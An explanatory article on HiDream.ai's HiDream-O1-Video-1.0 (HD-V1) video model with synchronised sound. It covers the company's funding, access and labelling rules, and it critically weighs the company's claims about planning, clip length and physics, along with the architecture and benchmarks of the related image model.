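# HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, HiDream.ai's video model with synchronized sound

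## What was released and who made it

HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 is an AI model that generates videos with sound from text, images or video. Its clips are 5 to 20 seconds long at 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television. The Beijing company HiDream.ai announced it on 15 September 2026. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 published the basic specification at 16:01 that day in a one-paragraph brief, *智象发布首款物理规律导向视频模型*.

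HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 also goes by two shorter names. Chinese reports of the announcement, such as 凤凰网科技's *智象未来发布首款物理规律导向视频模型HD-V1，双榜跻身全球第一梯队* (2026), call it HD-V1. HiDream.ai called it HiDream V1 in its international press release, *全球AI視频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量* (2026), which it issued two days later, on 17 September. The company markets the model as its first video model "oriented" towards physical laws and as natively omnimodal, meaning that one system handles text, pictures, video and sound from the start.

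Competing models from ByteDance (Seedance 2.5) and MiniMax (H3) both came out on 31 July, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 followed in August, according to *实测智象视频模型* (2026) by the technology outlet 智东西. HiDream.ai's main evidence that its model could compete with these was its image-to-video rankings at launch, fourth on Artificial Analysis and eighth on Arena.

### How a video generator works

Image-to-video generation makes a clip from a starting image and a written instruction. For example, someone might upload a photograph of a glass of water near the edge of a kitchen table and write "a cat pushes the glass off, and it breaks on the tiles." The photograph determines how the glass, the table and the light look in the first frame. The model has to generate everything after that, including the cat, the fall, the spilled water and the crash.

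A ten-second 1080p clip at 24 frames per second consists of roughly 1.5 billion numbers. It has 240 frames, each with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels (about 2.07 million), and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour. HiDream.ai gave no frame rate in its press release, but 24 is the usual rate for cinema.

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. To train one, engineers take a real clip $x$ and blend it with random noise $\varepsilon$. In one common recipe the blend is

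$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0, the clean clip, to 1, pure static. A neural network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and a description of the clip, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the error in that estimate, over a very large number of clips. Generation runs the other way. The system fills the frames with static, gets the network's estimate, removes a little of the estimated noise and repeats, often for some dozens of rounds. The early rounds settle roughly where the cat and the glass are, and the later ones fill in fur and splinters. The photograph and the instruction go into the network at every round, which is what ties the finished clip to them.

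The network in the middle is usually a transformer, which handles input and output in units called tokens. A token is a piece of a word in text, or a small patch of the picture in video. If the patches are 16 pixels on a side, each frame of the cat clip yields about 8,100 tokens and the whole clip about 1.9 million. Tokens can draw information from one another, so the contents of a patch of floor at second six can depend on the glass that left the table at second five. This helps keep things consistent over time, but it takes a lot of computation. When every token draws on every other, 1.9 million tokens make close to 3.8 trillion pairings, and doubling the length of the clip quadruples that number.

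That size is the reason for using a VAE, or variational autoencoder, a separate network that compresses the video before generation and restores it afterwards. A VAE that shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, would reduce the cat clip from 1.5 billion numbers to about 31 million. Diffusion then runs on the smaller version, and the second half of the VAE turns the result back into frames. Compression can lose fine detail, such as whiskers or the lettering on a cereal box, which the VAE then has to approximate. HiDream.ai built the image model in the same family without a VAE, according to its model page, *HiDream-O1-Image*, so it matters whether HiDream V1 also works without one.

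The sound must also match the picture, so the crash of a falling glass has to come on the frame where the glass hits the tiles. A developer can generate silent video and add a soundtrack afterwards, or generate video and sound together. HiDream.ai says that HiDream V1 generates them together.

### HiDream.ai

HiDream.ai was founded in 2023 and has its headquarters in Beijing's Haidian district, according to the World Economic Forum's *HiDream.ai* profile. Its Chinese name is 智象未来, often shortened to 智象. Tao Mei is the founder and chief executive, and Ting Yao is the chief technology officer.

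HiDream.ai had released a video model before HiDream V1. DoNews' *一家AI初创公司，凭什么跻身全球视频模型第一梯队？* (2026), a column so favourable that it is best read as promotion, dates the company's first public one to May 2024. That model was a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model with a transformer as its network), and HiDream.ai launched a consumer product, Vivago, on the same design. The team later experimented with combining diffusion and autoregression, which generates a sequence piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones.

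In June 2025 HiDream.ai released *vivago 2.0* on the web and on phones. Its image-to-video function animated a still picture and added effects and background music. Before HiDream V1 appeared, the company's product page, *AI Visual Creation Platform*, described a "model aggregator" with subscriptions from $7.90 a month and more than 10 million Android downloads. The video models on offer included OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and several versions of Kling, so HiDream.ai sells access to competitors' video models as well as developing its own.

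The O1 name belongs to four lines of models, all from 2026. HiDream.ai says that they share one architecture, UiT, short for Unified Transformer.

- HiDream-O1-Image, for understanding and generating images, came first, in the spring.
- HiDream-O1-World generates 3D scenes that a user can walk through and change, starting from a text prompt, an image or interactive controls.
- HiDream-O1-Embodied is for robots, and covers perception, prediction of what will happen next, and the planning of actions.
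- HiDream-O1-Video, the line to which HiDream V1 belongs, generates clips.

The company describes the whole set as a route to world models, which represent the state of an environment and predict how it changes, including in response to actions. HiDream-O1-Embodied came out a week before HiDream V1, and Yao presented it in *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026) as the move from simulating the world to operating in it. In the company's account, a video model supplies the part of the system that handles time and motion. That account does not establish whether a model that makes convincing clips also models the world in this sense.

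Dates for these models can differ by several days between Chinese and English sources. HiDream.ai launched HiDream-O1-World in China on 17 August, as 凤凰网科技's *智象未来发布HiDream-O1-World* (2026) reported the same day. The company's English release, *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* (2026), gives the launch date as "today", 24 August. The dates for HiDream V1 follow the same pattern but are only two days apart, 15 and 17 September.

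### Funding

HiDream.ai raised money four times in 2026. DoNews places the first three rounds in April, May and July. The July round, a Series C of RMB 1.5 billion, was by far the largest of the three. The company announced it on 27 July in *HiDream.ai Raises RMB 1.5 Billion Series C* (2026) and said the three rounds totaled more than RMB 2.1 billion, which leaves more than RMB 600 million for April and May together. It also claimed to be a unicorn, a private company worth at least a billion dollars, but did not give a valuation.

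ICBC Capital, Hongyi Asset Management, Dunhong Capital and a Sichuan technology fund of the National Social Security Fund jointly led the Series C. Regional government funds from Hefei, Xiamen, Hubei and elsewhere also invested. Two other investors, Huace Film & TV and the Shanghai Film New Vision Fund, come from the film and television industry, an obvious market for a video generator.

The fourth round, a C+, came on the same day as HiDream V1. The investors were Xinwei Capital, Jiaozi Capital and, for the second time in two months, ICBC Capital. HiDream.ai did not disclose the amount but said the money would go to model research, product development, computing infrastructure and uses in industry. Jiaozi Capital is a state-owned, wholly owned subsidiary of a financial holding company in Chengdu. Xinwei Capital, which manages close to RMB 10 billion, is the venture arm of a Shanghai group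 with a business in specialised chip manufacturing.

### Access, price and licence

On 17 September 2026, HiDream V1 was in internal testing. HiDream.ai said in a press release that it would open the model soon and that people would be able to try it on a site called HiHarness. The company gave no opening date or price, and it didn't mention a licence or the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it on one's own machine.

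Some outsiders got access to the model quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 published a hands-on test on 18 September, three days after the announcement, and another, 雷峰网, published *从海拉鲁到现实世界* on 30 September. Arena, a site where visitors compare clips from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, has also been able to run the model, since it has collected thousands of votes on the results.

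The only cost figure for HiDream V1 also comes from Arena. Arena's image-to-video board of 1 December 2026 lists $0.97 for the model, apparently the median cost of one video (Arena, 2026). It lists $0.70 for Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and $2.31 for Seedance 2.5 at 720p, so HiDream V1 is towards the cheaper end of the leading models. Its clips last between 5 and 20 seconds, so $0.97 works out at $2.91 to $11.64 per minute of video. Developers' own prices cover a wider range. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* lists what developers charge per minute of video through their APIs, the interfaces by which other software can call a model, including $2.55 for FLUX 3 Max and $34.12 for Seedance 2.5.

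The $0.97 figure comes from Arena, though, not from a HiDream.ai price list. It suggests that somebody has quoted Arena a rate for running the model, but it doesn't establish that the public can sign up and pay that rate. A company can give reporters and a voting site access while a model is still in closed testing. The evidence up to 1 December 2026 shows that journalists and Arena had access, but doesn't confirm that the public did.

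An earlier, undated version of the same Arena leaderboard has a single HiDream entry, marked "Proprietary", while MiniMax H3 is listed under a community licence. This suggests that HiDream.ai has not released the video model's weights. The company did release the weights of an 8-billion-parameter version of *HiDream-O1-Image* on 8 May 2026, and DoNews credits its open models with more than two million downloads. But HiDream.ai also keeps a commercial version of the image model, so the image release is only weak evidence that the video weights will be opened.

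### Labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require labels on synthetic video and sound. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. A service that generates realistic video for the public must put a visible notice on the opening frame and another near the player. For generated audio, the notice can be spoken or a recognisable rhythm of tones. The provider must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The cat clip would need a notice over the first view of the kitchen and a metadata label, which would survive if someone cropped out the notice but might not survive re-encoding.

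HiDream.ai did not explain in its September press release how HiDream V1 meets these requirements. DoNews reports that the company was among the first in China to complete official filings for both its model and its algorithm. Those filings register a system with the regulator, but they don't show what label, if any, a finished HiDream V1 clip carries.

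## What the company says about how the model works

HiDream.ai says that HiDream V1 plans a clip before generating it. The company's fullest account, the press release of 17 September, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量*, summarizes the method both as "understand first, then plan, then generate" and as "plan first, then generate jointly, then align with multimodal rewards". Aligning with rewards is part of training, so a user's request triggers only the understanding, planning and generating.

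### From request to clip

HiDream.ai says a module for "multimodal intent understanding" first analyzes the request, which can combine text, pictures and video. 凤凰网科技 reported on launch day that this module comes before the generator.

The system then writes a structured plan. HiDream.ai lists its contents as shot length, scene, character state, action and expression, framing, camera movement, dialogue and background sound. The list in 凤凰网科技 also includes focal length, which sets how wide the view is, and 智东西's includes lighting. All three lists probably leave out parts of a longer template.

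The model then generates the clip, modelling text, video and audio together so that each constrains the others. The company says the usual method, which makes the picture first and adds sound afterwards, lets lips, movements and impact noises drift out of step. It also says that movement in the picture affects the rhythm of the sound, while dialogue and sound effects help set the mood of a shot. 凤凰网科技 adds that background noise and music carry across a cut, and that a speaker's lips and breaths both match the words. HiDream.ai does not explain how the network does any of this.

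The company calls its reward training "Diffusion Reinforcement Learning". This generally means that the generator produces clips, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely. HiDream.ai says its reward model scores picture quality, meaning, movement, physical plausibility and sound. 智东西 connects three 2026 conference papers with this training: DMSampler (efficient sampling for reinforcement learning), DiffusionCompass (controlling output quality) and EvoID (keeping a person's identity constant). It credits them with "technical support" for the model's development, which does not establish how much of each was used in HiDream V1.

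It is also unclear whether the planner and the generator are one network. HiDream.ai markets the model as natively omnimodal, but 智东西 writes that the system analyses the request and then calls a multimodal understanding model to draw up the plan, which sounds like one model passing instructions to another. The two descriptions are consistent if the planner is built on the same UiT base, or if "native" refers only to the generator. The company hasn't said which is the case.

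If HiDream V1 handles vague requests well, that may be due to a good planner and have little to do with the unified architecture. A separate planner could be added in front of almost any video generator, and HiDream.ai's own image model comes with a comparable prompt agent. When 雷峰网 compared HiDream V1 with Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, it left each platform's default prompt processing on and treated the differences as part of the products.

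### A casual request turned into a plan

The plan below is an invented example that uses HiDream.ai's list of fields, because the company did not include a real plan in its announcement. Suppose the user uploads the photograph of the glass on the kitchen table and types "cat knocks the glass off, make it funny".

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Shot length | One shot of 6 seconds |
| Scene | The kitchen in the photograph, with daylight from the left and a tiled floor |
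| Character state | Cat awake and calm beside the glass; glass full at the start, broken at the end |
| Action and expression | Cat looks into the camera, nudges the glass twice, and watches it go over the edge at second 4 |
| Framing | Medium shot at table height, with the cat and the glass in the centre |
| Camera movement | Still at first, then a quick tilt down after the glass |
| Dialogue | A voice off screen: "Don't you dare." |
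| Background sound | Hum of a fridge, glass scraping on wood, a crash on impact, dripping water |

Most of this, including the voice, the second nudge and the camera tilt, is not in the user's request, and "funny" could have led to a quite different clip. A planner of this kind has to make up details, so it can get them wrong. DoNews describes the step as translating everyday language into a professional storyboard, which understates how much the system has to add. HiDream.ai does not say whether users can read or correct the plan before generation starts.

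There is still good reason to expect planning to help. Developers commonly train generators on long, detailed descriptions of clips, but people tend to type short, vague ones, and a plan brings the request closer to the training descriptions. It also gives picture and sound the same timing. For example, a glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, so if it goes over the edge at 4 seconds, the crash should come at about 4.4. The plan only specifies this timing, and the generator still has to put the impact and the noise on the same frame.

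### How the model sets the length of a clip

Many video generators take the length of the clip as a setting, so the user has to guess how long an event will take before seeing it. Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0, for example, accepts a duration of 3 to 15 seconds, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation page *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V (Alibaba)*.

Guessing the wrong length can spoil the clip. HiDream.ai says that if the window is too long, the picture lingers after the action ends, or the model stretches the action into slow motion. 智东西 describes the opposite case, in which a user asks for five seconds and the model squeezes an unfinished action into them. If the cat needs six seconds, a ten-second window leaves four to fill, while a five-second window rushes the nudges or cuts off the cat's last look at the floor.

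HiDream.ai says that HiDream V1 sets a video's length as part of its planning, between 5 and 20 seconds, based on how the event unfolds, how much time the action needs and the pace of the content. The company says this involves more than adding or dropping frames, and that users can describe an event without working out its length.

HiDream.ai says that duration is part of narrative planning, which suggests that a clip's length is set before generation begins. A standard diffusion model needs the number of frames fixed in advance because it starts from noise with the same dimensions as the finished clip. At 30 frames per second, the rate 雷峰网 measured in its HiDream V1 clips, the options range from 150 to 600 frames. If a model generated the clip piece by piece, the length could instead be settled along the way, and HiDream.ai has experimented with combining diffusion and autoregression.

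Even by the company's own account, the claim applies only to clips of 5 to 20 seconds. A request for just the glass hitting the floor would need several seconds of something else, and anything longer than 20 seconds has to be shortened or split up. Users can evidently ask for a specific length, since 雷峰网 set a target of ten seconds for every clip in its comparison, but HiDream.ai doesn't say how closely the system follows such requests.

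The choice of length also affects how much computation is needed, since a 20-second clip can require up to sixteen times as many token pairings as a 5-second one. HiDream.ai has not said whether it will charge users by the second when the system picks the length.

### The physics claim

In its press release, HiDream.ai says that the model's "generation logic" incorporates gravity, inertia, collision, deformation, materials, light and shadow, and spatial continuity, among other things. (Spatial continuity means, roughly, that things stay where they belong as time passes and the camera moves.) The company says this makes objects, characters and surroundings behave more in line with the laws of the real world. It also says that video generation no longer only simulates how things look, but now builds an understanding of how the dynamic world works.

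These are two different claims. One is about what happens in the clips, such as a falling glass speeding up, water spreading, and the cat's paw not passing through the table. Anyone can check that by watching enough of them. The other is about the model, and is true only if it has learned regularities that still hold in situations unlike its training clips. A convincing clip is weak evidence for that, because a model can also get a scene right by imitating the many similar scenes in its training data. 雷峰网 makes the same distinction in its otherwise warm review, saying that a clip that fits common sense does not prove generalisable physical knowledge.

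A DoNews column praises a HiDream V1 clip of a Formula 1 car whose engine note slides from high to low as the car passes. This is the Doppler effect, and its size depends on speed. For a car that drives straight past the microphone at 300 km/h, the pitch drops by about 39% between approach and departure. At 100 km/h, it drops by about 15%. Real recordings of passing racing cars contain this slide, so a model could reproduce a typical one without connecting it to the car's speed. Checking for that connection would require generating cars at several speeds and measuring whether the sound changes with the picture, and DoNews reports no such measurement.

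"Generation logic" is vague and could refer to several mechanisms. HiDream.ai could have selected training clips that show clear physical events, or the planner could describe consequences in words ("the glass breaks on impact"). 智东西 writes that the company strengthened physics in both generation and narrative planning. HiDream.ai doesn't claim to have a built-in physics simulator, which would be a much bigger step.

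The only concrete mechanism the press release describes is a reward model that scores physical plausibility, among other things. HiDream.ai says it built the reward model to match human perception and aesthetic preferences. Training against such a score should produce clips that people find plausible, but it does much less to correct errors that people don't notice, such as a Doppler shift of the wrong size. The company's description therefore supports the claim about clips better than the claim about understanding.

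The wording also shifts between sources. In the press release, chief technology officer Ting Yao says that progress depends on whether a model understands the creator's intentions and how objects, actions and sounds interact in the real world. A day later, 智东西 published what looks like the same statement, but with "the physical laws of the real world" in place of the interactions. Yao had already said in August, in *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap*, that AI was "beginning to genuinely understand" space, texture, inertia and light. The company habitually talks about understanding when it presents its models, so this language probably shouldn't count as a specific finding about HiDream V1.

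The company published no physics score for HiDream V1. When it launched HiDream-O1-World in August, 凤凰网科技 reported a physics score of 73.3 on WBench, a benchmark for interactive world models, along with gains of 13.6% in visual plausibility and 12.7% in causal fidelity over an unspecified industry average. It also named a paper, *DreamWorld*, which a major computer vision conference had accepted, and outlined how the model keeps a scene consistent over time. These figures don't measure how well HiDream V1 handles physics, since HiDream-O1-World is a different model with a different task.

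### What the announcement leaves out

HiDream.ai's press release does not include a technical report on HiDream V1, a parameter count, a description of the training data, an explanation of how the model represents sound, ablations or safety tests. None of these turned up in the September coverage by 凤凰网科技, 钛媒体, 智东西, 雷峰网 or DoNews either. 智东西 names three papers, which are the closest thing to technical documentation, but it presents them as research behind the training, not as a description of the model.

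The UiT name doesn't indicate the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a network), which would give a rough idea of its capacity and running cost. HiDream.ai released a version of *HiDream-O1-Image* with 8 billion parameters, and EqualOcean (2026) reported more than 200 billion for HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, which has the same architecture. HiDream V1 could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

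HiDream.ai hasn't disclosed its training data, which makes the physics claim hard to assess. Outsiders can't tell whether the model produced a good clip of a jump shot by applying something it learned to a new case or by closely following one of thousands of broadcast jump shots. They also can't tell whose footage and voices the company used, or on what terms.

HiDream.ai gives less detail about sound than about any other part of the architecture. A model can handle audio as a raw waveform, a chart of frequencies over time, or compressed tokens, and it can process audio in a separate branch or together with the video. 智东西 lists text, images, video, 3D and robot data, but not sound, as sharing one representation in UiT. But Yao says HiDream.ai designed HiDream V1 from the outset for a unified representation of text, video and audio. Other developers have been more specific. *SkyReels-V4* (2026),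 from the SkyReels team at Skywork AI, describes one branch that generates video and another that generates matching audio, with a shared text encoder.

HiDream.ai credits planning, joint generation and reward training with making clips better. Ablations, in which researchers remove or switch off one component and measure what changes, would help most in supporting this central argument. The company could run the same few hundred requests with and without the planner, or compare the model before and after reward training. Without such tests, nobody outside the company can tell which of these components improve the clips, or whether better data explains most of the improvement. The company also claims "comprehensive upgrades" in picture quality and consistency without naming the earlier model it is comparing against.

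The announcement does not cover refusals, impersonation or harmful content. The model can start from a photograph and produce matching speech, which makes it an obvious tool for faking videos of real people. HiDream.ai may well have tested for this during the closed trial, but it has not published any results.

HiDream.ai does not say whether the generator works at 1080p throughout or enlarges a smaller picture at the end, how long a clip takes to make, or whether the video model uses a VAE. By comparison, Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives its model's size as 8.3 billion parameters, describes the data curation, attention method and training stages, and states that a separate network increases the resolution.

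But Tencent released that model openly, and companies that sell access to closed models often publish less. xAI disclosed nothing about how it built Grok Imagine 1.0, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, yet the model entered Artificial Analysis' video rankings in first place. HiDream.ai's silence therefore doesn't indicate that HiDream V1 is weak, but it does mean that readers have only the company's word for why the model works.

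### What a press release can establish

A press release is good evidence of what a company claims and when, and it can settle simple facts the company controls, such as the model's name or whether it is in internal testing. Outsiders can easily check some of the specification, and 雷峰网 did receive files of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels from HiDream V1. Claims about causes are harder to check. A reader can time a clip but can't tell from it whether a planner set its length or whether joint modelling put the crash on the right frame.

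The release is also imprecise about some claims that outsiders can check. HiDream.ai says Artificial Analysis runs standardised, reproducible benchmark tests, in contrast to the user votes on Arena. But Artificial Analysis states that its image-to-video ranking also comes from blind votes, cast by evaluators it has vetted. HiDream.ai also says that HiDream-O1-World came first on the overall WBench leaderboard, whereas in August it had claimed first place on Navi, a sub-leaderboard for navigation and viewpoint control. The model may have topped the overall leaderboard later, but the company gives no date or score.

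Press accounts of how the model works inside all appear to go back to HiDream.ai, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. 钛媒体 and 凤凰网科技 published the company's claims within hours of the announcement without testing them, and 智东西 repeats its description of planning, joint generation and rewards word for word. The independent material in 智东西 and 雷峰网 is what their reporters saw and heard in the clips they generated.

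## The architecture published for the company's image model

HiDream.ai says HiDream V1 uses UiT, but the company's fullest public account of UiT is about a different model. The technical report *HiDream-O1-Image*, which the company released on 10 May 2026, describes a generator of still images up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels and covers both the open 8-billion-parameter version and the much larger Pro version. The report mentions video only as a source of training images and as something people might make from the finished images.

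### Removing the VAE and the text encoder

Most image generators chain together three separately trained networks: a text encoder, a diffusion transformer and a VAE. The text encoder, often CLIP or T5, turns the prompt into lists of numbers.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, list smoothed textures, degraded edges and faulty small lettering among the typical effects of VAE compression. The diffusion transformer can't recover detail that the VAE has discarded. They add that the VAE learns to reproduce existing images, and the compressed form that does this best may not be the easiest one to generate from. HiDream.ai makes a similar complaint about the text encoder, which is trained separately from the image generator and so may not be well matched to it.

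Some newer models drop the VAE and work directly on pixels, but most of them keep the text encoder. *Iris-3B* (2026), for example, describes an image model that denoises raw pixels but encodes the prompt with a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. UiT uses neither a VAE nor a text encoder. A single transformer receives the prompt, any reference pictures and the noisy pixels in one sequence, and outputs the finished pixels.

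### What goes into the transformer

If someone gives the image model the photograph of the kitchen table and asks for a cat next to the glass, UiT turns everything into three types of tokens.

- Text tokens carry the instruction. They come from the vocabulary that the underlying language model already has.
- Condition tokens carry the photograph. A visual encoder called SigLIP-2 turns it into tokens that mainly describe what is in the picture, and a small trained layer converts these into the transformer's own format.
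- Generation tokens carry the new picture, which starts out as noise. The system cuts it into square patches, and each patch becomes one token.

One extra token encodes $t$, the current stage of denoising. For each generation token, the last layer outputs a patch of clean pixels, and the system assembles the patches into an image.

During training, HiDream.ai blends a clean image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ by the rule

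$$x_t = t\,x + (1 - t)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is the clean image, so $t$ runs in the opposite direction from the common recipe $(1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$. Take one pixel on the rim of the glass, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If its true value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25, the blend is

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times (-0.4) = 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1.$$

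The network receives −0.1 and should output 0.8. It cannot determine 0.8 from −0.1 alone, because infinitely many combinations of pixel and noise values give the same blend. It must also use the surrounding pixels, the instruction and the photograph.

HiDream.ai's image model estimates the clean image, whereas many diffusion models estimate the noise. Either estimate can be calculated from the other. For a noisy pixel value of $-0.1$ that is 25% clean image and 75% noise, an output of 0.8 implies that the noise was $(-0.1 - 0.25 \times 0.8)/0.75 = -0.4$. The choice still matters in training, particularly without a VAE. Yan and colleagues explain that real images fill only a small, structured part of the space of all possible pixel values. Noise has no such structure, so it is harder to output at full resolution.

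To generate an image, the system moves each pixel a little way towards the current estimate and then runs the network again. The example pixel's rate of change is $(0.8 - (-0.1))/0.75 = 1.2$. The full model takes 50 steps, with an average step size of 0.02, so a typical step would move the pixel from −0.1 to −0.076. The next estimate may differ slightly because the rest of the picture has changed too.

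DiffSynth-Studio, an outside toolkit, multiplies the noise in this rule by 8 by default in its implementation of *HiDream-O1-Image*. The technical report gives no such factor. With it, the example pixel would be $0.2 - 2.4 = -2.2$. The extra noise is probably needed because neighbouring pixels in a large image are so similar that ordinary noise averages out and leaves the layout visible. *HIUNI* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) addresses this in a similar model by increasing the noise with the square root of the number of image tokens, up to a maximum of 8. Successive video frames are even more alike than neighbouring pixels, so a video version of UiT would probably need its noise levels retuned.

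UiT also applies different attention rules to different types of token. Language models normally use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, because they write text from beginning to end. A picture has no such order, so UiT keeps the causal rule for text and condition tokens but lets generation tokens draw on everything, including one another. A patch showing the cat's paw can draw on the word "cat", the table in the photograph and the patch where the glass is. The word "cat" can't draw on the half-finished picture, so its noise doesn't disturb the way the model processes language.

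### How HiDream.ai trained it

The main training objective compares the network's output with the real image. Used alone, this kind of comparison can rate a blurred cat above a sharp one whose fur is one pixel out of place. HiDream.ai therefore adds two perceptual losses, LPIPS and one based on the vision model DINO. Both run the generated and real images through an existing vision network and compare the extracted features, which depend more on shapes and textures than on exact pixel values. The company doesn't say how much weight each loss has.

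Training had three stages, at increasing resolutions. The first used billions of image-text pairs, with images of 512 × 512 pixels, and also trained the model to write text and answer questions about pictures. The second, at 1,024 × 1,024, added editing and placing a given person or object in a new scene. The third used only images above 2,048 × 2,048, to improve fine detail. Doubling an image's height and width gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many token pairs, so it makes sense to do most of the training on small images.

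HiDream.ai then trained the model on several hundred thousand selected examples and applied reinforcement learning with several reward models. It also made a faster version, Dev, by training a copy to match the full model's results in 28 steps instead of 50. According to the *HiDream-O1-Image* model page, the full version uses guidance, which usually means running the network twice per step, with and without the prompt. Dev doesn't use guidance, so it should need about 28 runs instead of 100.

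Some of the image model's training pictures were taken from video. Two frames from the same clip can serve as a before-and-after pair for editing, and frames from several clips can form a multi-panel image. The model has therefore learned something about how scenes change, but only from still frames.

### The prompt agent

A separate language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. HiDream.ai calls this language model the Reasoning-Driven Prompt Agent and says it works through layout, the look of each subject, "physical logic" and any lettering. It outputs the rewritten prompt in English, the reasoning, and the background knowledge it used, but only the rewritten prompt goes to the image model.

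The agent in the first open release was Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the image model has. Users can also connect another language model through a standard interface. HiDream.ai writes in its technical report that it fine-tuned the agent on examples of good reasoning, but the release of 8 May linked to Google's own weights. The company released its refiner on 14 May, along with the version described in *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 for Text-to-Image Generation*.

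As with HiDream V1's planner, the agent may contribute as much to good results as the image model does. If a user asks for "the glass just after the cat pushed it", the agent might write that the glass is tilted in mid-air with water leaving the rim, and the image model then only has to draw that.

### Benchmark results and outside comparisons

HiDream.ai tested both sizes of the model against competitors on several measures. GenEval uses simple prompts about objects, such as their number, colour and position, while DPG uses long, detailed prompts. HPSv3 is a model that predicts human preferences, CVTG-2K measures the accuracy of words drawn in images, and GEdit and ImgEdit test image editing.

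| Test | 8B | Pro (200B+) | Best outside model in HiDream.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 (GPT Image 2) |
| DPG | 89.83 | 90.30 | 88.63 (Seedream 4.0) |
| HPSv3 | 10.37 | 10.47 | 10.21 (GPT Image 2) |
| CVTG-2K | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.900 (GPT Image 2 and Seedream 4.0) |
| GEdit | 7.60 | 7.67 | 7.67 (GPT Image 2) |
| ImgEdit | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.73 (GPT Image 2) |

HiDream.ai's 8B model does well for its size. Qwen-Image, which has 27 billion parameters including its text encoder, scores 0.87 on GenEval and 88.32 on DPG. The 8B model is much better than Qwen-Image at putting objects in the right position (0.93 against 0.76) but worse at producing the right number of them (0.79 against 0.89).

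The larger model has at least 25 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but it scores only 0.02 higher on GenEval and about half a point higher on DPG. These small gains may reflect the limits of the tests more than those of the model, since scores are already close to the maximum. The larger model improves much more on some editing tasks, such as extracting an object from a picture, where the ImgEdit score rises from 2.05 to 4.35.

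HiDream.ai made these measurements itself, and the report contains at least one error. On a test HiDream.ai built for combining one person with up to ten objects in an image, the 8B model's scores on the harder settings are 7.50 and 7.48 in the text but 7.47 and 7.65 in the table. The difference doesn't change the overall results much.

A bigger concern is that GenEval and DPG may no longer measure what people want. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another image model, describes a significant gap between these two benchmarks and human preferences, and omits both from its main evaluation for that reason. HiDream.ai's results fit this. Its 8B model beats every outside model in the company's GenEval and DPG tables, but the company's entry in Artificial Analysis' text-to-image arena, where people vote on images, came eighth after entering on 5 May under the codename Peanut. The company's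 technical report identifies that entry as HiDream-O1-Image, while its model page identifies it as Dev-2604, the faster text-to-image variant.

The best later comparison comes from a competitor, Baidu, whose ERNIE Team compared its own model, HiUni, with several others on Qwen-Image-Bench. This benchmark rates quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, realism and creativity. HiUni has 4.9 billion parameters, including 0.9 billion used only for generating images.

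| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.23 | 48.48 |
| GLM-Image | 48.19 | 47.86 |
| HiUni | 47.98 | 47.70 |
| HiDream-O1-Image (8B) | 47.58 | 47.59 |

HiDream.ai's model scores lowest of these four, by small margins. Its weakest category is creativity, where it scores about 41 in both languages, against 47.30 and 45.37 for Qwen-Image. It also scores below Qwen-Image on the OneIG benchmark, with 0.518 against 0.548 in Chinese and 0.521 against 0.539 in English.

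Baidu has an interest in the result, and judging by its name, the benchmark probably comes from the same Alibaba team as Qwen-Image. The prompt agent could matter too, since HiDream.ai's model would probably score lower without it, especially on creativity. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 8B model matches or beats Qwen-Image in general. The 8B model looks like a strong open model for its size that does best on the benchmarks its developer chose.

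### What "unified" covers

HiDream.ai calls the image model "natively unified", and it does appear to have no separate text encoder or VAE. DiffSynth-Studio loads a single network that does the work of the text encoder, the diffusion transformer and the VAE. The instructions for ComfyUI, a program for running image models, include a VAE decoding step, but the documentation also describes the data at that point as full-size pictures with three colour channels, so the step probably just reformats pixels.

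The image model still relies on several ready-made parts. Reference pictures go through SigLIP-2, a separately trained image encoder. The 8B transformer started as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, so much of its ability to handle language and relate words to pictures came from Alibaba. HiDream.ai names no starting model for the Pro version. The perceptual losses use other pretrained networks, though only during training, and the prompt agent is another large model that runs before the rest of the system. "Unified" fairly describes the central transformer, which processes text and pixels together, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that HiDream.ai trained a single system from scratch.

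HiDream.ai also credits this design with the model's good scores, but gives little evidence for this. The company compares finished models that differ in data, size and training as well as architecture. It includes no ablations, such as training the same network with a VAE or with a separate text encoder.

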